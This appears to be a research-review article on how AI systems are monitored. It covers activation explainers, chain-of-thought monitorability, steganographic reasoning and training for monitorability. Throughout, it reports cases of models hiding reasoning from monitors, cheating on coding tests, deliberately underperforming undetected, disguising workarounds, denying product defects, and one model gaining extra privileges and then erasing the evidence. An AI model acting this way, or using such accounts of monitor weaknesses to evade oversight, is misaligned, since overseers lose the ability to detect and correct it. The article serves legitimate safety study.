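Reading relabelled explanations normally has the same effect as reading the original explanations with the meanings swapped. A monitor's success therefore depends on whether it shares the explainer's conventions, and the reconstruction score doesn't show whether it does. Lewis's signalling game allows the same freedom, since players who swap the words for rain and sun do as well as anyone else.

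The proof shows that misleading pairs with perfect scores can exist, but not that training produces them, because the warm start and the penalty for drifting favour some conventions over others.

### The right conversation, but not the right account

Denamganaï then tested directly whether monitors can use the explanations. Training does not require the explainer's text to rule out false accounts of the same activation, so Denamganaï predicted that monitors would recognise which conversation an explanation came from but struggle to tell a true account of that conversation from a similar false one.

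The test used released pairs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B and worked as follows.

1. A language model reads a conversation and writes one or two true sentences about it, for example about its topic.
2. The same model edits this account into up to eight rivals, each with one or two claims changed. A rival might say "copyright" where the true account says "trademark".
3. A monitor receives the explanation, the activation or the transcript, and ranks the accounts.
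4. The monitor repeats the task with evidence from a different conversation, which shows how much the wording of the accounts gives away.

If A is the share of rivals that the monitor ranks below the true account and A₀ is the share with the wrong evidence, the gain is

$$\frac{A-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

A monitor has a gain of 0% if its evidence doesn't help it, and 100% if it is perfect. With Qwen's explanations, a language model ranked 61.5% of the rivals below the true account, compared with 56.3% when it was given the wrong explanation. That gives a gain of only 12%.

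The table covers 96 conversations with Qwen. The second column shows how often monitors preferred the true account to accounts of other conversations. The last two columns show the gain against close rivals, first with the true account as written and then with a paraphrase.

| Monitor and its evidence | Other conversations | Gain, original wording | Gain, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, transcript | 97.0% | 99.7% | 91.8% |
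| Language model, explanation | 85.7% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| The pair's own reader, explanation | 78.6% | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma's reader, explanation | 80.6% | 18.1% | 7.3% |
| Linear probe, activation | 85.7% | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The readers served as monitors by converting the explanation and each account into activations and measuring how similar the explanation's were to each account's. Their gains against close rival accounts nearly disappeared when the true account was paraphrased, so they had mostly responded to its wording. The language model's small gain remained after paraphrasing. It was about twice as large with Gemma's explanations, at roughly 25%, but still far below the gain possible with the transcript.

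The near-perfect transcript result is partly due to how the rival accounts were selected, because a model that read the transcript had already removed those it couldn't reject. But a small, separate model that only judges whether one text implies another also gained 63% from the transcript, so the differences between the accounts were plain enough in the original text.

This failure apparently occurred because the details were missing from the text, not because the explainer had hidden them in a private code. If it had, its own reader should have used them better than an outsider. For Qwen, the gains of its own reader and the outsider, Gemma's reader, were within a point of each other on the original wording, and Gemma's reader was slightly ahead on the paraphrases.

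The result for Gemma is less clear. Its own reader gained 12 points more than Qwen's did on the original wording, which suggests some shared convention, but it did 18 points worse on the paraphrases. Denamganaï has no explanation for the reversal. Private conventions may make Gemma's explanations harder for outsiders to use, but they can't account for the failure of both pairs. The control also covers only the kinds of detail in these accounts, so it can't rule out that the pairs have a code for something else.

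Denamganaï also mentions a study by Anurin in which one model's reader could still use another model's explanations, but with a loss equal to 20% to 60% of the gain from joint training. Part of that gain therefore seems to depend on using an explainer and reader that were trained together. Some of this dependence could be harmless, since two models may also represent the same topic differently.

### Did a hint cause the answer?

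A transcript is always a better source than an explanation of activations for facts about a conversation, so explanations would be most useful for facts that the transcript doesn't settle. Denamganaï tested whether explanations could show that a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D, had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. If the model chose B without the hint and D with it, the hint had caused the answer. In the control cases, the hint pointed to the answer that the model would have chosen anyway. The transcripts of the two cases look alike.

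The activation just before the answer contained relevant information. A linear probe gave a hint-driven case a higher score than a control case 72% to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76% to 87% for Gemma. But none of the 465 explanations from Qwen or the 630 from Gemma mentioned a hint. Monitors that read these explanations gained at most 8% in any version of the test.

The hint had changed the model's answer, but the explanations described only the question. They came from a single position in each prompt, and explanations from other positions might have mentioned the hint. Even so, the result supports Šekrst and Geld's warning that a regulator might treat the absence of an incriminating explanation as proof of innocence.

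*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a related test on Qwen3-8B, a newer model. Bazzani and Mossing gave a judge 48 labelled explanations as examples and asked it whether a misleading mark beside one option had caused a wrong answer. The judge's scores rose during the first 100 rounds of joint training and then stopped improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. Denamganaï's probes suggest that activations do contain this information, at least for the professor's opinion and similar hints, so the explainer may be leaving it out.

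### Words that a model was trained to conceal

Explainers do better with information that is prominent throughout an activation. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied the released explainers to models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The secret words were "moon", "ship" and "snow", and none of them appeared in the prompts.

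At positions where the text was identical for all three words, the explanations named the model's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time. The explainer couldn't have guessed the word from the prompt, which was the same for all three. The word couldn't have come from the explainer's own parameters either, because the explainer was a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning. In Anthropic's auditing game, the explainer had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own parameters remained a possible source of the answer.

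In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and gave the explainer the difference. The explanations revealed the secret word for most of the models. The explainers also worked on sums and differences of activations. For an analogy such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", the researchers added the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracted the one for "man". In such tests, the explanation named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted one.

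These results are hard to explain if the words are mainly a private code. They also don't contradict the 2% figure, because fine-tuning had made a single word important across the whole prompt, while most of the claims in the flip test concerned incidental details of web pages. Both findings fit the developers' advice to rely on recurring themes rather than single claims.

### Rewarding true claims

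If training doesn't reward truth, an obvious remedy is to add a reward for it, as Bazzani and Mossing tried with their Qwen3-8B pairs. Their study isn't fully independent, since Mossing works at Anthropic and co-wrote the original paper, and Bazzani took part in its fellowship programme.

They first trained each pair for 500 rounds in the usual way. For another 50 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 scored every explanation from 1 to 9 for accuracy, and higher scores increased the explainer's reward. Claude compared the claims with the preceding text and with several possible continuations. The added reward accounted for about half of the variation in the total, so the explainer still had to help the reader.

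This short phase made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. The only clear loss was that the explanations less often mentioned concepts the researchers had added to the model's activations. Selecting among finished explanations improves accuracy much less. When Dingeto used a judge to pick the most truthful of five explanations, the share of false claims fell only from 75% to 69%.

Penalizing false claims throughout training also reduced errors, but it made the explanations vague. One source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary explainer placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with the penalty described only an academic event, probably at a university. Vagueness scores rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 with the short phase.

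The judge can check claims about the text but not claims about what the model intends. In the short phase, it was instructed to give claims about intent neither credit nor blame. The reward therefore improves the claims that people could already check against the transcript. It is unknown whether the explainer also becomes more truthful about the model's reasoning.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that more joint training doesn't always help. Every test score improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, the explanations became worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model had solved a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Recovery of secret words continued to rise for most of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, using different models and tests, had reported that their explanations grew more informative throughout training. An auditor therefore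 can't rely on a rising FVE to judge whether the explainer is getting better at the task that matters.

### How Anthropic uses the explanations

Anthropic uses the method despite these faults, mainly to find things worth investigating. Bazzani and Mossing describe two cases. In the first, during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used it to look for times when the model seemed to reason about how its work would be graded, although neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned grading. In the second, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to gain extra system privileges and then removed the evidence. The explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

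A false lead wastes investigators' time, but they can check it by other means. An automatic monitor that decides whether to stop a model needs far more reliable explanations, and it must also detect when they leave out an important fact.

Anthropic wants such monitors anyway because models' written output may reveal less about what they are doing as they solve more problems without writing out their reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. The company is therefore putting more effort into tools that inspect activations directly. Lindsey writes that this concern makes it more urgent to evaluate these tools as well as improve and deploy them.

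## Chain of thought as an explanation the model writes to itself

The written output that Lindsey expects to reveal less is mostly chain of thought, the text in which a language model works through a problem before answering. A model adding fifteen numbers, for example, may write each running total before giving the sum. Developers use monitors, usually other language models, to read this text for signs of cheating or other misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, this can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and answers.

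### One network in both roles

Given a prompt X, the network first generates its reasoning Z, one token at a time, and then generates the final output O from both X and Z. It uses the same parameters to act as the explainer when it generates Z and as the reader when it generates O.

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the network makes several attempts at each problem and a grader scores the final answers. The update then makes every token of the better attempts more probable, including the reasoning. Rewarding correct answers therefore trains the network both to write useful reasoning and to use it, but doesn't require the words to keep their ordinary meaning. The jointly trained pairs have the same incentive, though three things weaken the comparison.

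Writing out its reasoning helps a model reach its answer. A network performs a limited amount of computation for each token, but it can solve longer problems by writing down intermediate results and building on them. In *Conceptual Steganography* (2026), models that had to answer without reasoning lost 20 to 33 percentage points of accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 28 to 43 points on a set of mathematics problems. By contrast, the words that an explainer picks from a beer review don't help it work out the rating. Denamganaï draws a similar contrast with natural language autoencoders, whose explanations are written afterward and never influence the model they describe.

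The network can still read the question when it writes the answer, whereas the reader of a rationale receives only the selected words. The network therefore has less need to encode the answer in its reasoning, but it can also ignore that reasoning.

Finally, the network has learned from human writing before this training begins, so it starts out using words in their ordinary meanings. That makes a private language less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the translation networks had also learned English before they began to use "punk" for a child.

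### Leaving out a cause, fitting an answer, and encoding

Reasoning can mislead a person in three ways that are easy to confuse.

A chain of thought can leave out a real cause of the model's answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that irrelevant features of a prompt can bias a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. This still happens in current models such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In one set of health questions, OpenAI made a controlled change to the prompt that shifted the model's answers. The reasoning contained what the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls an "independent-looking rationale", so a monitor could hardly tell that the change had mattered.

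A model can also write reasoning to fit an answer it already has. STaR, a training method that Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, has the model do this by design.

1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for each training question.
2. The method keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers.
3. For the questions the model got wrong, it receives the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it.
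4. The model trains on the reasoning from both sources, with the hints removed, and the cycle repeats.

The hints let the model learn from problems that it couldn't yet solve. The reasoning from step 3 may be sound, because knowing the answer often helps the model find a valid route to it. But the method checks only the final answer, so an argument that merely leads up to the hint also passes, even if it is as empty as the leaking templates in e-SNLI. Training on that argument with the hint removed then teaches the model to present it as if it had worked the answer out that way.

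The third possibility, and the only one that is encoding, is that the wording carries information beyond its meaning. The table compares the three for a multiple-choice question where the model answers B.

| Failure | Example | Effect of rewording the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A cause is missing | A hint led to B, but the reasoning doesn't mention it | Little or none |
| The reasoning fits a known answer | The model settled on B and then argued for it | Little or none |
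| The wording carries extra information | Opening with "So" rather than "Thus" signals B | The signal disappears |

### Paraphrasing the reasoning

Researchers test whether a model encodes information in the wording of its reasoning by rewording the reasoning and measuring whether accuracy falls. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 as one of several tests of faithfulness. Paraphrasing made little difference to accuracy, which suggested that the models weren't relying on particular phrasing. Some of the other tests were less reassuring, because on certain tasks the researchers could alter the reasoning substantially without changing the answer. On those tasks, the models were apparently ignoring much of their reasoning rather than encoding anything in it.

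*Conceptual Steganography* repeated the comparison with newer models. The researchers removed the marked final answer from each piece of reasoning and gave the rest, with the problem, to a model that could only state an answer. Its accuracy with paraphrased reasoning was within about one percentage point of its accuracy with the original. The test is less demanding than it sounds because reasoning often reaches its result before the marked answer, and a paraphrase would preserve that result.

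In 2025, Roger proposed a more elaborate test that checks whether the wording helps another model learn. Anthropic used it when evaluating Claude Opus 4.6.

1. Collect reasoning that led to correct answers from the model under suspicion.
2. Have a separate model paraphrase it.
3. Train one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases.
4. Compare the two copies. If the copy trained on the originals solves more problems, their wording probably contained something useful.

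*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) objects that the test depends on step 2. If a code survives the paraphrase, both copies can learn it and will do equally well, as they would with no code. The paper argues that a language model's paraphrase can't reliably remove every kind of code. Tests on explanations of activations have the same weakness, since paraphrasing an explanation that names the wrong Korean king leaves the name in place.

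Other evidence suggests that such codes are still hard to use for reasoning. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) found that models almost never did better when they hid their working in other text than when they wrote none. OpenAI also reports no sign of such hidden reasoning in Astra. Hiding reasoning is harder than hiding a short message, which requires only a convention, because the text has to carry every intermediate result in a form that the network can keep computing with.

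### What the system card for Astra reports

Reasoning is becoming less informative even without codes. The Astra system card measures monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can infer facts about a model's behaviour from what it reads. In some tests, the monitor must determine whether a change to the prompt influenced the answer. In others, it must identify the method the model used or predict a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats. The score combines how often the monitor detects the behaviour when it is present with how often it correctly reports that it is absent.

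Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter reasoning, which is sometimes empty and often leaves out or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. When the researchers compared longer pieces of reasoning of similar length, the gap largely closed in three of the tests but remained in two others, including the health questions.

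Some of the reasoning had also become less plain. In a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily deliberate concealment. The euphemism misleads through its ordinary meaning, not as a code, and anyone who compares it with the program can see the mismatch.

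Final answers showed the opposite pattern on some tests. Astra's answers to the health questions acknowledged the added influence more often than Sol's did, even though its reasoning revealed less. A monitor that read only the actions and answers therefore did better with Astra than with Sol, though one that read everything generally did worse with Astra.

OpenAI found two further changes in Astra that matter for monitoring. Astra can do much more without writing any reasoning, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can do this way may have grown about tenfold. Astra is also far better at controlling its reasoning when a user asks it to, for example by avoiding certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5.

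In one case, Astra was told to think about anything except a history question. It described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then answered the question correctly. The model may have already known the answer and needed no reasoning, which is a simpler explanation than a code hidden in the description of the mug.

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes another possible cause of the increase in control. Part of the network uses "recurrent depth", which lets it repeat some of its internal computation, so some of the reasoning never appears as text. OpenAI is fairly confident that the architecture doesn't account for the increase. It says the increase correlates with the ability to do without written reasoning, and it is still investigating the cause.

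### Keeping rewards away from the reasoning

Training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to keep misbehaving without revealing this in plain words. Developers therefore try to avoid rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself. Anthropic (2025) stated in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it still did not train on the chain of thought. OpenAI has the same aim and is fairly confident that no significant direct pressure of this kind affected Astra.

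The rule against grading a model's reasoning during training is easy to break by mistake. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally graded the reasoning in some training runs for models it had already released. Its analysis found no clear loss of monitorability. An outside reviewer judged in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

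*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets that OpenAI uses to test monitorability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers publish results for their own models.

Rewarding only the answer doesn't fully protect the reasoning, because the reward still trains the network that writes it. Sullivan and Koller's small models drifted under this kind of reward. Two lines of research therefore try to train for better reasoning instead.

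### Removing the question

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) make the model answer from its reasoning alone. They call this Markovian training, after processes in which the next state depends only on the current one.

1. The model reads the question q and writes several pieces of reasoning, each up to a fixed length.
2. The question is no longer available. The same model has to predict the known correct answer a from each piece of reasoning.
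3. A frozen copy of the original model does the same with its own reasoning, Z′, and sets the baseline.
4. Training makes the reasoning with the higher rewards more probable and improves the model's ability to use it.

The reward is

$$R=\ln \pi_\theta(a\mid Z)-\ln \pi'(a\mid Z')$$

where π_θ is the model in training and π′ the frozen copy. If the trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the frozen copy gives it 0.2, the reward is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A further penalty applies when the model's reasoning moves away from what the original model would have written.

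Training visibly changed Llama 3.1's reasoning. Before training, when the model had to add fifteen numbers below 100, it listed them and gave a total such as 2,314, although the highest possible sum is 1,485. After training, it added them one at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and, for comparison, includes a second version that could still read the question.

| Task | Before training | Question available | Question removed |
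|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.6 | 63.3 | 57.1 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 36.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 21.4 | 68.7 | 55.5 |
| Short word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 |

Removing the question lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points, though the loss on general knowledge was 13 points. Viteri and colleagues then deleted or replaced parts of the reasoning. The model without the question usually lost more accuracy than the model with it, by 25 points on the science questions and about 5 on school mathematics. Much of this gap follows from the design, because a model that can still read the question can use it when the reasoning is damaged.

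The change also brings back the select-then-predict arrangement and its incentive to encode the answer, a drawback that the accuracy figures don't show. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle work out the answer first and store it in the text, or use a code to copy the question. They think this is unlikely because of the penalty, the length limit and the difficulty of solving the problem before writing anything down.

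They tested whether Llama's reasoning contained a private code by giving it to other models. As training made the reasoning more useful to Llama, it also became more useful to Mistral, Phi and even GPT-2, which is much older and weaker and probably couldn't decode anything sophisticated. This is good evidence that most of the useful content is in ordinary language. But the test shows only that the scores rose together, so some of Llama's gain could still depend on conventions the other models don't share. The test also wouldn't detect reasoning that simply states the answer, because that would transfer just as well.

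Viteri and colleagues claim only that the reasoning is sufficient for the answer, and they did not test the reasoning on people. A model could still reach an answer while reading the question and then write an argument to fit it, which is the second of the three failures.

### What a monitor could learn at best

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, ask how much reasoning can help a monitor. Let Y be the property of interest, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. They compare an ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning with one that reads only the prompt. If δ is the difference in accuracy, then

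$$0\le\delta\le\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$$

where I(Y; Z | X) is the information that the reasoning gives about Y beyond the prompt, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With 0.02 nats, the reasoning can improve accuracy by at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points. With none, it can't help at all.

Reasoning can determine much of the output without revealing the property. Y depends only on the prompt and the output, so the information splits into two parts:

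$$\underbrace{I(O;Z\mid X)}_{\text{about the output}}=\underbrace{I(Y;Z\mid X)}_{\text{about the property}}+\underbrace{I(O;Z\mid Y,X)}_{\text{about everything else in the output}}$$

If the reasoning for a program determines only the names of its variables, all the information it gives about the output falls into the second part. A monitor still can't tell whether the program cheats. So even when a model needs its reasoning to solve a problem, people may not be able to monitor it.

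Real monitors also fall short of the ideal. Anwar and colleagues bound the shortfall in accuracy by √(2ε), where ε is at most the sum of two errors. The *information gap* is the difference between the output the monitor predicts from the reasoning and the output the model will produce. The *elicitation error* is how badly the monitor would judge the property even if it were given the output.

A private code increases the information gap but does not change I(Y; Z | X). A model that monitors itself knows its own code, so the information gap is zero, but it may still misjudge the output, which is an elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, which are poor at hidden reasoning.

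### Training for monitorability

The same paper proposes rewarding reasoning for the information it gives about the output. The model writes n pieces of reasoning for one prompt, each followed by an output. For output oᵢ and its own reasoning zᵢ, the reward is based on

$$\log \pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\Big)$$

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three other pieces of reasoning. The average is 0.35, so the value is log(0.8/0.35) ≈ 0.83. If the output is equally likely after all four, the reasoning made no difference and the value is 0. Nobody has to label misbehaviour, and no monitor is involved, so the model isn't trained to satisfy a particular monitor.

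The model could also earn this reward by signaling its outputs through a code of arbitrary phrases, since each output would then become much more likely after its own reasoning. To discourage this, the follow-up paper *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) limits how much the model's outputs, given the same prompt and reasoning, may differ from those of the model before this training. Giving an old phrase a new meaning changes the outputs that follow it, so it counts against this limit.

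In the terms of the earlier cases, this is a mild form of freezing the reader. The researchers separate writing from reading within the single network. The information reward changes only how the model writes its reasoning tokens, and the constraint applies only to its output tokens. But the constraint preserves how the starting model reads, so it would also preserve any code that model already used.

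One experiment started from a small coding model that usually cheated on its tests and had learned to keep this out of its reasoning. The table shows how four versions of the model behaved and how well a fixed monitor performed when reading their reasoning.

| Training | Programs that cheat | Correct programs | Cheating detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
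| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Information reward | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward and constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Longer reasoning alone hardly helped the monitor. The full method increased detection from almost zero to 37.4%, with few false alarms, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. Much of the improvement came from the model more often writing reasoning that led to a correct program, which left less cheating to detect.

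In a second experiment, a customer-support model had learned to deny product defects and hide its reasons. With the constraint, denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor detected 93.1% of the rest, up from 39.5%. The denials stopped without it, so the constraint doesn't always give the best result.

A third experiment addressed short reasoning, which accounts for most of Astra's decline. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly, which lowered its monitorability on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their method recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. In this experiment, a simple reward for longer reasoning was competitive with their method.

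Anwar and colleagues also checked whether models earned the reward by copying the answer into the reasoning. Removing the copies made little difference to monitorability. In the coding and customer-support tests, the reasoning influenced the output more after training and agreed with it more often. On three sets of harmful requests, the monitors improved but the measured influence did not, so better monitoring doesn't prove that the reasoning has become a fuller account of how the model decides. The researchers haven't established whether the gains survive further training or a model that tries to evade monitoring.

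### How long reasoning will stay readable

In July 2025, about forty researchers from several AI companies and other institutions argued for monitoring models' reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a new and fragile opportunity and asked developers to measure how well reasoning can be monitored and report the results. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, gives two reasons for optimism: current networks have to write down their reasoning on difficult tasks, and they struggle to suppress information even when told to.

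METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, discusses an experiment that supports both points. Two Gemini models had to solve a hard science question while making their reasoning appear to be about another subject. Neither could evade the monitor without becoming significantly less accurate. In early 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

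Astra weakens both reasons. It can control its reasoning, so suppression is no longer as difficult, and it can work without reasoning, so it has to write things down on fewer tasks. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that it seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head", according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). The post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that within a year, reasoning will very probably no longer serve the purpose OpenAI uses it for.

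The argument from difficulty still holds for tasks that a model can't complete without written reasoning, because Astra apparently can't conceal reasoning that it needs. These tasks probably include the most complex kinds of misbehaviour. But the argument covers fewer tasks as models become able to do more without written reasoning, and some harmful acts, such as deliberately doing badly on a test, may require little reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected.

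A model's ability to hide its reasoning is also different from its tendency to do so. Most of the worrying results for Astra come from tests that told it to evade monitoring, although in some cases it tried to do so just because it knew about a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a similar difference in Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to. OpenAI says it will not let monitoring decline further beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It is looking at monitors that read activations as one alternative.
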